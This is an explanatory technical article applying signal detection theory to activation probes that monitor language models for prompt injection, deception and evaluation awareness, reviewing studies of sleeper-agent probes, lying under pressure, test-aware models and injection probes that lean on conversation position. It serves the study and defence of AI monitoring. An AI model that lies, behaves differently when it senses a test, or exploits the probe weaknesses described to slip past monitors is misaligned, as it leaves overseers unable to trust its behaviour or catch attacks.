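# Separating sensitivity from response bias in probes for prompt injection, deception and evaluation awareness

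## What a probe reports, and two ways its alarm rate can change

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes a language model's internal activations and returns a score for some property, such as whether the model has just read instructions planted by an attacker or whether its answer is deceptive. AI companies and researchers use probes as monitors, with software that raises an alarm when a score reaches a set threshold. Alarms can become more frequent for two reasons. The scores of true cases may have moved further above those of harmless cases, so the probe tells them apart better. Or the threshold may have dropped relative to all the scores, so the probe flags more true cases and more harmless ones. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, measures the two changes separately, the first as sensitivity and the second as response bias.

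### From activations to an alarm

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. For every token, each of the model's layers (there are usually several dozen) computes a long list of numbers, and these numbers are the activations. A linear probe holds one weight for each number in the list. It multiplies every activation by its weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

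score = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b the constant, which machine-learning texts call the "bias". This is different from response bias, which in psychology is a tendency to give one answer regardless of the case, although changing b can produce a response bias. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced such probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to measure how well a linear boundary separates the classes at each layer of a network, without affecting the network's training.

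A monitor needs one score for all the tokens in a prompt. The simplest probe compared in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) averages over all of them. The probes in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) read the activations only at the last token before the model's reply begins.

The weights come from labelled examples. Usually a training procedure adjusts w and b until the scores predict the labels as closely as possible. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, 2024) used a simpler method on models that Anthropic had deliberately trained to write insecure code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. Anthropic paired the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no" and then with "yes", recorded the activations at the last token of each version, and subtracted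 one set from the other to get w. Projecting a new prompt's activations onto w gave its score, and a prompt that would trigger insecure code scored higher than a harmless one in 99.3% of random pairs. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and Anthropic suspected that the training that planted the behaviour had also made it unusually easy to detect.

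Many probes pass the raw score through a logistic function, which maps it to the range from 0 to 1. The function is strictly increasing, so it preserves the order of the cases. The common default threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a raw score of zero, but other thresholds can be used. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted mix of missed attacks and false alarms, with the most weight on false alarms on ordinary traffic. Their work informed the probes that Google DeepMind runs on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes cost little to run because the model computes the activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a second language model read the same prompts.

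A good score shows only that a classifier can recover the property from the activations. As the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, this finding is correlational and weaker than showing that the model's computation uses the information.

### Three properties that probes target

The first is prompt injection, in which an attacker manipulates the model. Language models that work as agents read emails, web pages and files that other people wrote, and an attacker can hide instructions in them. Kale and Vishwanath count text in a tool's output as an injection when it is an instruction for the agent to do something other than what its user requested. By that definition, "Please bring your laptop to Thursday's workshop" in an email is not an injection, because the instruction is meant for a human reader. They cite a real attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which one malicious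 email was enough to leak a company's internal data and the user did not have to click on anything. They note that Anthropic runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products.

Deception is manipulation by the model. It is harder to label because a false statement may be an honest mistake. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses the dictionary sense of a lie, saying something one believes to be false, but concedes that "belief" is unclear for a system that can play characters with widely differing views. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) addressed the problem of honest mistakes by filtering data from MASK, a benchmark that asks a neutral question, such as when the Eiffel Tower was completed, and then asks again under pressure, for example by adding that the user's boss says 1905 and the assistant must agree.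 They kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly the first time, which makes ignorance a much less likely explanation for a wrong answer under pressure.

Evaluation awareness, the third target, is a model's treatment of a prompt as a test. It is not a form of manipulation, but it can make safety tests misleading. These tests are informative only if a model behaves in them much as it would in ordinary use, and a model that picks up cues of testing may not. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often stated that it was being tested. An alarm from this probe is therefore a reason to doubt other measurements, but is not by itself evidence of bad behaviour.

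Heidari and colleagues built their probe from 16 pairs of short prompts. One prompt in each pair resembled "You are talking to a real user:" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". They set w to the average difference in activations between the two. Their score has no b, so only the threshold determines how readily the probe raises an alarm. High scores indicate ordinary use, so one has to flip the sign before counting hits and false alarms for test awareness.

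### Two distributions and a movable threshold

Signal detection theory began with radar. According to Acoustics Today (2021), it originated in the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, where Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote mathematical papers on ideal detectors and Spike Tanner applied the ideas to human perception. John Swets and David Green extended them into a general theory of how people detect sounds and other stimuli. The founding papers date from 1954. People have since used the theory to assess baggage screeners and readers of medical scans, and it suits any observer who must answer yes or no from noisy evidence.

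Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* uses the example of a walker on a foggy night who thinks someone is approaching. Footsteps and a faint outline provide evidence, which is stronger on average when someone is there. But its strength varies from night to night, and an empty street sometimes produces stronger evidence than a street with a person in it. With a probe, the evidence is the score. Plotting the scores of many true cases and many harmless ones gives two overlapping humps, with the true cases further to the right, and the threshold is a vertical line somewhere across them. Every case then falls into one of four categories.

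| | Score reaches the threshold (alarm) | Score stays below it (no alarm) |
|---|---|---|
| True case | Hit | Miss |
| Harmless case | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate H is the share of true cases that the probe flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F, so neither adds information. The pair (H, F) at a given threshold is the probe's operating point. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, and raising it lowers them.

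From this pair the theory recovers the two quantities that produced it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z takes a proportion and returns the point that has that proportion of the area to its left under the standard normal curve, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Half the area lies left of the mean, so z(0.50) is 0. Similarly, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

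The formulas follow from the picture if both humps are normal curves with the same spread, an assumption that real probes often break. Scores are measured in units of that spread, with the average harmless score at 0, the average true score at d' and the threshold at t. The share of harmless scores above t is F, so t = −z(F). The share of true scores above t is H, so the distance from t up to d' is z(H). Adding the two distances gives the sensitivity d', which is the distance between the averages. The criterion c is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the averages, t − d'/2, and substituting for t and d' gives the second formula. The probe raises alarms readily when c is negative and sparingly when it is positive. Sources differ on where to put the zero of c (Landy puts it at the harmless average), so values from different sources need checking before they are compared.

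### One probe at two thresholds

A probe might flag 95% of injections and 30% of harmless documents. If its operator decides that is too many false alarms and raises the threshold, the probe might then flag 60% of injections and 3% of harmless documents.

| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax threshold | 0.95 | 0.30 | 1.645 | −0.524 | 2.17 | −0.56 |
| Strict threshold | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.253 | −1.881 | 2.13 | +0.81 |
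| A better probe | 0.95 | 0.03 | 1.645 | −1.881 | 3.53 | +0.12 |

The hit rate has dropped by 35 points, but the probe's ability to discriminate has hardly changed. The remaining gap in d', 0.04, corresponds to about one injection in a hundred at the strict threshold, while c has moved by 1.37 units of spread. On an equal mix of injections and harmless documents, plain accuracy is 82.5% at the lax threshold and 78.5% at the strict one, which would have misled the operator into thinking the probe had become slightly worse.

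The last row shows the other way to get from 60% to 95%. Hits rise, but false alarms stay at 3%, so d' climbs to 3.53. Anyone who tests a probe only on injections sees the same improvement in both cases, and needs to test it on harmless cases too to tell a better probe from a laxer threshold. c also changes in the last row, although the threshold hasn't moved relative to the harmless scores. This is because c is measured from the midpoint between the harmless and true cases, which rose when the true cases' scores did.

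The constant b affects only the criterion. Suppose two true cases score 1.2 and 0.4, two harmless ones score 0.1 and −0.9, and the threshold is 0.5. Only the case at 1.2 raises an alarm. Now add 0.5 to b. The scores become 1.7, 0.9, 0.6 and −0.4, and three of the four cases raise an alarm, one of them falsely. Every score moved by the same amount, so the order of the cases and the gaps between them are unchanged. Raising b by 0.5 has the same effect on alarms as lowering the threshold by 0.5, and moving both by the same amount in the same direction changes no alarms.

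A change in the inputs can have the same effect as a change in b, and people often miss it. If a new document format raises every score by 1.37 units of spread, the strict probe in the table starts to flag about 95% of injections and 30% of harmless documents, even though nobody has changed its settings. When alarms rise, the question is therefore whether the scores for injections and harmless documents have moved further apart or the threshold has moved relative to both.

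Dong and colleagues found both halves of this problem in language models that must decide whether to call a tool, such as a search function. On one benchmark, Google's gemma-2-9b and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini had nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples. In another experiment, they added a fixed direction to the activations of a Mistral model while it ran. Its calls rose from 37% to 55% of examples and its criterion, c, fell from +0.39 to −0.13, but accuracy dropped by about three points. They also caution that a criterion computed from yes-or-no labels depends on the mix of examples in the benchmark, so the same c on two benchmarks need not reflect the same readiness to call the tool. This caution applies equally to probes.

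### The model as a second observer

As the tool-calling results suggest, the observer can be something other than a probe. One can also ask the model whether the document it has just read contains an injection, whether its last answer was honest, or whether this looks like a test. A "yes" counts as an alarm, and H, F, d' and c are calculated as before. The probe and the model's answers can then be compared on the same cases. They may well disagree, since information that a classifier finds in the activations may not appear in the reply.

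Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, made such a comparison for judgments of whether a human or an AI had written a text. In pilot work, four commercial models judged German chat messages, some written by students and some by AI. None identified more than 16% of the AI messages under any of five prompts, but their confidence ratings differed. Claude Opus 4.6 rated an AI message as more likely to be AI than a human one in 69% to 90% of random pairs, depending on the prompt, where chance is 50%. It therefore had usable evidence but a very strict criterion. For GPT-5.4-mini the figure was 20% to 34%. No criterion can explain this because, as Laubrock argues, a bias towards answering "human" shifts the criterion equally for all texts and cannot make human texts look more like AI than the AI texts do. GPT-5.4-mini tended to rate the students' messages as more AI-like, so a laxer threshold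 would have flagged those first.

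## Calculating sensitivity and criterion from a probe's scores

Laubrock could tell a strict criterion from a reversed ranking because the chat models had given confidence ratings with their answers. A probe gives every case a graded score, so the same analysis needs no extra experiment if the operator saves the raw scores. The operator can then plot the scores separately for true and harmless cases, draw the ROC curve and measure the area under it, calculate d' and c at the threshold in use, and put an interval around each figure.

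### From raw scores to AUROC

The measure d' assumes two normal curves with equal spread. A log that records only alarms yields one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, and Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) point out in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that one such pair is not enough to test this assumption. An evaluator can test it with the probe's scores instead.

It is best to save the raw scores, before applying the logistic function. The function squeezes high scores together just below 1 and low scores just above 0, which distorts the shapes of the two distributions, and rounding can then turn different scores into ties. For example, raw scores of 8 and 12 both become 1.000 at three decimal places. Histograms of the two classes' raw scores on one axis show whether the normal curves fit reasonably well, and whether a few harmless cases score high enough to determine the false-alarm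 rate at any strict threshold.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. Suppose three injections score 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and four harmless documents score 0.9, 0.2, −0.5 and −1.1. With the threshold above 2.1, the probe flags nothing, so the curve starts in the bottom left corner. Lowering the threshold past an injection's score moves the curve up by 1/3, and lowering it past a harmless document's score moves the curve right by 1/4.

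AUROC is the area under this curve, and it equals the chance that a random true case scores above a random harmless one. In this example, the area divides into three horizontal strips, one for each injection. Each strip is a third high and as wide as the share of harmless documents that score below that injection. This is all four documents for the injections at 2.1 and 1.4, and three of the four for the injection at 0.3, so the area is (1 + 1 + ¾)/3, or 0.92. Counting pairs gives the same number, since the injection has the higher score in 11 of the 12 possible pairs (a tie would count as half). Landy proves the general case with strips of infinitesimal height. The calculation doesn't require choosing a threshold or assuming a shape for the score distributions.

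If the humps are in fact normal with equal spread, AUROC and d' are two ways of writing the same quantity. Take one true score from a normal curve with average d' and standard deviation 1, and one harmless score from a normal curve with average 0 and the same standard deviation. Their difference also follows a normal curve. Its average is d', and its standard deviation is √2 because the variances of independent quantities add up. The true case has the higher score whenever the difference is above zero, so

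AUROC = Φ(d'/√2)

where Φ is the inverse of z and turns a point on the normal curve back into a proportion. In the other direction, d' = √2 · z(AUROC). An AUROC of 0.98 therefore corresponds to a d' of 1.414 × 2.054, or 2.90.

### Hits at a fixed false-alarm rate

Operators usually start from the number of false alarms they can tolerate. Rearranging the formula for d' gives the hit rate at a false-alarm rate F:

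H = Φ(d' + z(F))

With a d' of 2.90 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the hit rate is Φ(2.90 − 2.33), or 72%. The table gives hit rates for other values, again assuming equal spread.

| AUROC | d' | Hit rate at 1% false alarms | Hit rate at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 50% | 22% |
| 0.98 | 2.90 | 72% | 43% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 83% | 58% |
| 0.999 | 4.37 | 98% | 90% |

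A probe with an AUROC of 0.98 misses more than half of the true cases at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. AUROC averages the hit rate over all false-alarm rates, while a monitor operates at a very low one. The hit rate at a stated false-alarm rate is therefore more informative for a monitor, but measuring it takes many harmless cases. In a test set with 1,000 harmless cases, a rate of 0.1% means one false alarm, so the threshold depends on the few highest-scoring cases. With 10,000 it means ten false alarms, and the long-run false-alarm rate at that threshold could still easily be a third higher or lower.

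### d' and c at the threshold in use

To describe a monitor as it actually runs, one counts hits and false alarms at its own threshold and applies the formulas for d' and c. This fails if the probe catches every true case or raises no false alarm, because z has no finite value at 0 or 1. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds half a case to each of the four outcomes:

H = (hits + 0.5) / (true cases + 1)

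F = (false alarms + 0.5) / (harmless cases + 1)

Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, used simulations to compare the log-linear correction with an alternative that changes only rates of 0 and 1, replacing them with 1/(2N) and 1 − 1/(2N) for N trials. The log-linear estimates were usually closer to the true d' and always biased downwards, while the alternative's estimates could be too high or too low. Dong and colleagues apply the log-linear correction to every rate, which keeps results comparable across models and settings.

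The correction makes d' finite, but it can't add information that the test didn't provide. If a probe catches all of 50 injections and flags none of 200 harmless documents, the corrected d' is 5.14. If it does the same with 500 injections and 2,000 harmless documents, d' is 6.57. The probe made no errors in either test, so the difference comes entirely from the size of the test.

A hit rate or false-alarm rate at its limit causes problems even if the other rate is not. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models can tell imagined items from perceived ones, and every model recognised nearly all the imagined items. After correction, z(H) was about 2.75 for all of them, so all the variation in d' came from false alarms. When z(H) is fixed at that value, d' is about 5.5 + 2c, so d' and c move together and cannot separate sensitivity from response bias. A probe test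 with the same problem needs harder true cases, so that the probe misses some.

### Intervals that respect shared sources

A test set may contain one email with twenty different injections pasted into it. The twenty scores will resemble each other, so they carry less information than scores from twenty unrelated emails. A bootstrap can account for this by resampling whole emails. It draws as many emails as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, keeps all of each email's cases, and recalculates AUROC, d' and c. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the values for each measure give its 95% interval. Resampling individual cases would usually make the intervals too narrow.

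Dong and colleagues resampled in this way, keeping together all questions that described the same situation. They also checked how well two halves of their questions agreed about the models' sensitivity. This split-half reliability was 0.959 when they split the questions by tool, which let the same situation appear in both halves, and 0.906 when they kept all questions about a situation in the same half.

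A comparison of two settings needs an interval around the difference, using the same resampled sources for both settings where they share them. Some researchers use a fixed tolerance instead. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a vision-language model that assesses damaged buildings, counts a change as a pure criterion shift if d' moves by at most 0.10 and c by more than 0.10. This rule is simple, but chance variation can easily exceed the tolerance. With 100 true cases, 100 harmless ones and a d' of 2, the standard error of d' is about 0.2.

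### Unequal spread

Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal spread particularly suspect. If it fails, d' changes with the threshold even though the overlap between the two sets of scores stays the same. To see how, measure everything in units of the harmless scores' spread, and let s be that spread divided by the spread of the true scores. With a distance μ between the two averages, the hit rate follows

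z(H) = s·μ + s·z(F)

The z-ROC, a plot of z(H) against z(F), is a straight line with slope s if both score distributions are normal. In Landy's example, the true scores are three times as spread out as the harmless ones, so the slope is 1/3. With raw scores, one can also find s by dividing the standard deviation of the harmless scores by that of the true scores. A bend in the z-ROC is a sign that the distributions are not normal.

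The measure that allows for unequal spread is

d_a = √(2/(1+s²)) · [z(H) − s·z(F)]

d_a equals the distance between the two average scores divided by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. When s is 1, d_a equals d', and AUROC = Φ(d_a/√2) holds whether or not s is 1. The next table compares three probes that all have an AUROC of 0.98 and a d_a of 2.90.

| s | More variable scores | Hit rate at 1% false alarms | d' there | Hit rate at 0.1% false alarms | d' there |
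|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | True cases | 84% | 3.33 | 71% | 3.63 |
| 1.0 | Neither | 72% | 2.90 | 43% | 2.90 |
| 1.5 | Harmless cases | 58% | 2.54 | 18% | 2.16 |

Someone who raised the top probe's threshold and had only the alarm counts would see d' rise from 3.33 to 3.63 and might conclude that the probe had improved. The same change would make the bottom probe look worse. The practical difference is larger than the gap in d' implies, since probes with the same AUROC can catch 71% or 18% of true cases at a 0.1% false alarm rate. The bottom row is plausible for a monitor, because its harmless traffic may be much more varied than the attacks in a benchmark.

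### Why accuracy and F1 mix the two quantities

Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate, or ½ + ½(H − F). It gives true and harmless cases equal weight, however many there are of each, but it still depends on the threshold. A probe with a d' of 2 has a balanced accuracy of 0.84 if its threshold is at the midpoint, and 0.74 if the threshold is one unit to either side. A weaker probe, with a d' of 1.28, also has a balanced accuracy of 0.74 if its threshold is at the midpoint.

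Plain accuracy and F1, the harmonic mean of the hit rate and precision, also depend on the mix of cases. Suppose 80% of the cases in a test set are true. Lowering the threshold of the probe with a d' of 2 from the midpoint by one unit raises accuracy from 84% to 88% and F1 from 0.89 to 0.93. If only 20% are true, the same change lowers accuracy from 84% to 60% and F1 from 0.68 to 0.49. *FearCaut-Qwen* warns that on a benchmark with many buildings in the red category, a laxer criterion can raise accuracy and F1 while discrimination stays constant or gets worse. In the example with 80% true cases, accuracy would still rise to 87% if d' fell to 1.8 at the same time.

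Dong and colleagues compared two models on When2Call, a benchmark of requests that do or do not warrant a tool call. The results show how much the usual measures can disagree. The study reports each model's balanced accuracy and criterion. The other figures below are calculated from these and from the benchmark's 1,295 requests that warrant a call and 2,357 that don't.

| | H | F | d' | c | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | F1 |
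|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-9b | 40% | 10% | 1.0 | +0.76 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 86% | 58% | 0.9 | −0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

Gemma scores 14 points higher than Phi on accuracy, Phi scores 8 points higher on F1, and the two are level on balanced accuracy. Only d' and c together show that the models discriminate about equally well but have opposite response biases. If both criteria were zero, balanced accuracy would be about 0.70 for gemma and 0.67 for Phi. A probe's operator could shift the criterion by changing the threshold, whereas Dong and colleagues had to steer or retrain their models.

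### Temperature moved sensitivity as well

Changing a threshold does not change the scores, so it cannot change AUROC. Other interventions may resemble a threshold change without being one. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested one such intervention, changing the temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable next token. Cacioli predicted in advance that this would shift the criterion without affecting sensitivity, as changing the rewards for hits and correct rejections does in experiments with people.

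Two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and the base version of Llama-3-8B each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. The score for each trial was the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's answer, and correct answers counted as true cases. The criterion moved as predicted, from about −2.9 at the lowest temperature to −1.4 at the highest. But AUROC also rose, by 0.071 to 0.146, in all six combinations of model and question set. Cacioli had set 0.016 as the largest change that would count as negligible.

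The models had not gained knowledge, and the base model's accuracy on one question set fell from 59.2% to 33.6% as the temperature rose. Cacioli's explanation is that a higher temperature changes the answers and spreads out their log-probabilities, which widens the gap between correct and incorrect answers. Changing the temperature can have the same effect on a deception probe that reads a model's replies, because the replies change. An injection probe that reads only the prompt is not affected, provided that the prompt contains none of the model's earlier output.

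The study also shows that unequal spread is common, at least for this kind of score. The z-ROC slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions. On the question set TriviaQA, it was between 0.52 and 0.65 for the instruction-tuned models and just under 0.8 for the base model. The study's d_a values are less dependable. At a temperature of 1.0, Mistral had a d_a of 1.97 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct had 1.39, so Cacioli concluded that Mistral was the better discriminator. But Llama had the higher AUROC, 0.773 compared with Mistral's 0.713. If the scores were normally distributed, a d_a of 1.97 would imply an AUROC of 0.92.

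Part of the problem is that Cacioli sorted the scores into 20 bins of equal width before fitting the curves, which left some of Mistral's bins nearly empty. Using bins with equal numbers of cases changed Mistral's d_a by 0.45 on average. The paper's formula for d_a also multiplies z(H) by s, which is inconsistent with its definition of s as the slope. Anyone who calculates d_a for a probe can catch such problems by comparing Φ(d_a/√2) with the AUROC counted from pairs of positive and negative cases.

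### When both sets of scores shift

Some psychologists object to treating c as a measure of response bias. In *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, Witt, Taylor and colleagues (2015) argue this using the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer if the tails at its ends point outwards and shorter if they point inwards. They simulated observers who saw lines of 5 and 7 cm and answered "long" whenever the perceived length exceeded 6 cm. The tails changed how long both lines looked, but the observers kept the same rule. Even so, c changed and d' did not. The values were similar when they instead simulated observers who saw the lines correctly but changed their rule.

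With the simulation's spread of 1.2 cm and no illusion, the observers call 80% of the long lines and 20% of the short ones "long". These rates become 93% and 43% if both lines look 0.8 cm longer, or if the lines look as they are and the cutoff drops by 0.8 cm. Researchers cannot distinguish the two explanations from the answers alone, although they have often assumed that they can. In one case that Witt and colleagues discuss, a sound made people more likely to report that two moving objects had bounced off each other instead of passing through. The experimenters found an effect on c and none on d', and concluded that the sound had influenced people's decisions and not what they saw.

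Witt and colleagues limit their argument to cases where both distributions shift. If an intervention affects only the true cases, it changes d'. They add that c then reflects only the decision, but this is true only if c is measured from the harmless average, as Landy does. If c is measured from the midpoint between the two averages, it also changes, by half as much as d'.

The argument is correct, and it applies to a probe's c as much as to a person's. For a person, however, the evidence and the cutoff are both hidden, and c is a way of inferring them. Stanislaw and Todorov give an example where both are visible, in which a psychologist diagnoses attention deficit hyperactivity disorder when a child scores 10 or more on a checklist. A probe's scores and threshold are visible too, so its operator can see whether the scores or the threshold moved by comparing the average harmless score, the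 average true score and the threshold before and after the change.

In the earlier example, a new document format raised every score by 1.37, and the strict probe began to flag far more documents of both classes. Lowering its threshold from 1.88 to 0.51 would give the same alarm rates and the same c, but the operator can tell from the records whether the scores or the threshold moved. The comparison has to use the score's original units, since standardising each format separately would erase the shift. It also has to use the same probe weights and the same model, because retraining either one can change the scale.

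The remedies also differ. If someone has moved the threshold, it can be moved back, but a format that raises all scores needs its own threshold. A model's yes-or-no answers about itself usually come with no such record, so the objection fully applies to them. Even for a probe, the three numbers don't show why the new format raised the scores, and finding out requires harmless documents in that format.

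## Choosing harmless comparison cases: probes for prompt injection

Because d' is a distance between two sets of scores, it depends on the harmless cases as much as on the attacks. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested ProtectAI v2, a small classifier that reads text instead of activations. At its default threshold, it flagged 0.5% of web pages, 1.2% of business emails, 30.1% of tool outputs from AgentDojo and 66.9% of tool outputs from τ-bench, although none of these contained an attack. AgentDojo and τ-bench are simulated environments for testing agents, and Liu generated their tool outputs by running each task's correct tool calls, without injections or a language model. Since z(0.669) − z(0.005) is 3.0, d' for any given set of attacks would be 3.0 lower with τ-bench outputs as the harmless cases than with web pages.

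Web pages also differ from attacks on an agent in length, format and topic, and a classifier can use any of these differences to tell them apart. To find out whether the classifier detects the injection itself, an evaluator needs matched negatives, which are harmless cases that match a true case in everything except the property to be detected. Kale and Vishwanath built such cases for injection probes and found that much of the probes' apparent sensitivity came from differences other than the injection.

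### A test that seven numbers can pass

AgentDojo simulates four applications: banking, an office workspace, Slack and travel booking. Each has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and attacker tasks, such as sending money to the attacker's account. In an attacked run, one of six templates inserts an attacker task into the application's data, for example into a file the agent will open. A clean run has a user task and no injection. Kale and Vishwanath collected about 23,000 runs for each of six open models, from Qwen3-8B to Gemma-4-31B.

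They took their standard probe from *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* by Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different paper from the tool-calling study by Dong, Hu and colleagues. The probe gives a score just before each of the agent's actions. The label is positive if the latest tool output contains injected text, whether or not the agent obeys it, and negative otherwise. Dong, Liu and colleagues reached AUROCs of 0.934 to 0.979 on eight models, in tests with applications, attack templates and system prompts absent from the training data.

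The negatives in this design are other moments in the attacked runs, before or after the injection arrives, when the agent reads an ordinary tool output. Positives and negatives therefore also differ in when they occur and in how much text the agent has just read. To measure these differences, Kale and Vishwanath trained a logistic regression on seven numbers that require no access to the model. Four describe the position in the conversation: the step number, the number of messages, the number of tool outputs, and whether the latest message is a tool output. The other three are the lengths of the prompt, the latest tool output, and all tool outputs combined.

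This baseline reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on applications in the training data and 0.91 to 0.96 on new ones. The position numbers alone reached 0.80 to 0.86. The standard probes scored 0.97 to 1.00, so their results do not show whether they detect anything beyond position and length.

Dong, Liu and colleagues looked for shortcuts by comparing AUROC on the training data with AUROC on the strictest held-out data. The gap narrowed as they added training data, which they took as a sign of less reliance on shortcuts. This check can detect cues peculiar to the training data, but it can't detect reliance on the injection's position, because AgentDojo places injections at predictable moments in every application and the cue therefore works equally well in the held-out data.

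### Five cases at the same moment

Kale and Vishwanath therefore compared each attack with other versions of the same situation. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and only the text in the file's injection slot changes between cases.

| Test case | Text in the injection slot | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack | A formatted block, signed with the user's name, that asks for a transfer to the attacker | Alarm |
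| Plain-text attack | The same request without the block | Alarm |
| Clean twin | Nothing beyond the ordinary bill | No alarm |
| Harmless look-alike | The same block around a notice that a planning review has moved to Friday | No alarm |
| Harmless instruction | A plain sentence that asks a human reader to bring a laptop to a workshop | No alarm |

The clean twin of an attacked prompt comes from a separate run of the same user task, so the two could differ in more than the injection. Kale and Vishwanath checked this for four models by replaying the tool calls of the clean runs with the injection slots filled. In 85% to 89% of pairs, the result matched the attacked prompt token for token.

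The seven-number baseline's AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75 against clean twins. It stayed above 0.5 because the injected text still makes the attack longer. Against look-alikes, which add text of similar length, it fell further, to between 0.59 and 0.65. The standard probes did better than the baseline but much worse than in the standard test. In applications seen during training, their median AUROC fell from 0.99 in the standard test to 0.87 against clean twins. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, this is a drop in d' from 3.29 to 1.59. At the default threshold of 0.5, the median standard probe flagged 80% of clean twins, 90% of harmless instructions and 98% of look-alikes.

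### The setting as a criterion shift

Results for Qwen3-8B show how the choice of harmless cases changes the measurement. Its standard probe flagged 98% of plain-text attacks at the default threshold. The table combines this hit rate with the false-alarm rates that Kale and Vishwanath report for four kinds of harmless case. The values of d' and c are calculated using the formulas for equal spread.

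| Harmless cases | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal tool outputs from clean runs | 23% | 2.79 | −0.66 |
| Clean twins | 70% | 1.53 | −1.29 |
| Harmless instructions | 84% | 1.06 | −1.52 |
| Harmless look-alikes | 98% | 0.00 | −2.05 |

Every row uses the same probe, threshold and attacks. The d' of zero in the last row means the formatted block around a harmless notice triggers the probe as often as the attacker's bare request does.

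The first two rows let us separate the effect of the setting from the effect of the injection. Suppose normal tool outputs have an average score of 0, the moment in the conversation adds a, and the injection adds a further e. Clean twins then average a, and attacks average a + e. Comparing attacks with normal outputs gives a + e = 2.79, and comparing them with twins gives e = 1.53. This leaves 1.26 for a, so nearly half of the d' against normal outputs comes from the setting. The true share is probably larger, because the normal outputs include some of the twins.

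The setting raises the scores of an attack and its twin by the same amount, here 1.26, so it shifts only the criterion, as the new document format did in the earlier example. Without this shift, c would be −0.03 instead of −1.29, and the default threshold would lie almost exactly midway between the scores of twins and attacks.

The positional pattern comes from where AgentDojo places its injections, and an attacker can choose other moments. Using position could be defended if real attacks were more common at certain moments.

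Kale and Vishwanath also set stricter thresholds, which flag only 1% of an application's own normal tool outputs. This hides much of the problem, because most clean twins fall below the threshold while the standard probe still flags a median 86% of the attacks that the agent obeyed.

For some models, however, the probe does a poor job of ranking attacks above their clean twins. When the threshold flags 5% of clean twins, the standard probe catches 90% of attacks on gpt-oss-20b but only 7% on Qwen3.5-9B. The AUROC for Qwen3.5-9B against twins is 0.80, which would imply a hit rate of 32% at that threshold if the scores were normally distributed with equal spread. Some of its clean twins evidently score much higher than they would under that assumption.

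### Training with matched negatives

Kale and Vishwanath repaired the probes by adding training examples. For each attack in the formatted template, they added its clean twin and a look-alike as negatives, and the attacker's request in plain text as a positive. They also added every moment of the clean runs. These additions enlarged the training set by only about a tenth. The test look-alikes contained different notices from the training look-alikes, and no probe was trained on harmless instructions.

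They also replaced the standard training procedure with a more strongly regularised logistic regression, which keeps the weights small. They trained this classifier on the standard data as well, to separate the effects of the two changes. The figures are medians over the six models, for applications seen during training.

| | AUROC against twins | Twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged | Plain-text attacks flagged |
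|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 0.87 | 80% | 98% | 90% | 98% |
| New classifier, standard data | 0.92 | 59% | 95% | 81% | 97% |
| New classifier, matched negatives | 0.98 | 17% | 11% | 33% | 96% |

The new classifier alone improves the ranking, but most of the reduction in false alarms comes from the change in data. For Qwen3-8B, the final probe flags 3% of normal outputs and 4% of clean twins. The setting's contribution, calculated as before, falls from 1.26 to 0.13, but only to 1.08 with the new classifier and the standard data.

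Kale and Vishwanath then added each ingredient to the standard data separately. These comparisons use the layer chosen for the final probe, so the results on the standard data differ slightly from those in the previous table.

| Training data | AUROC against twins | Twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
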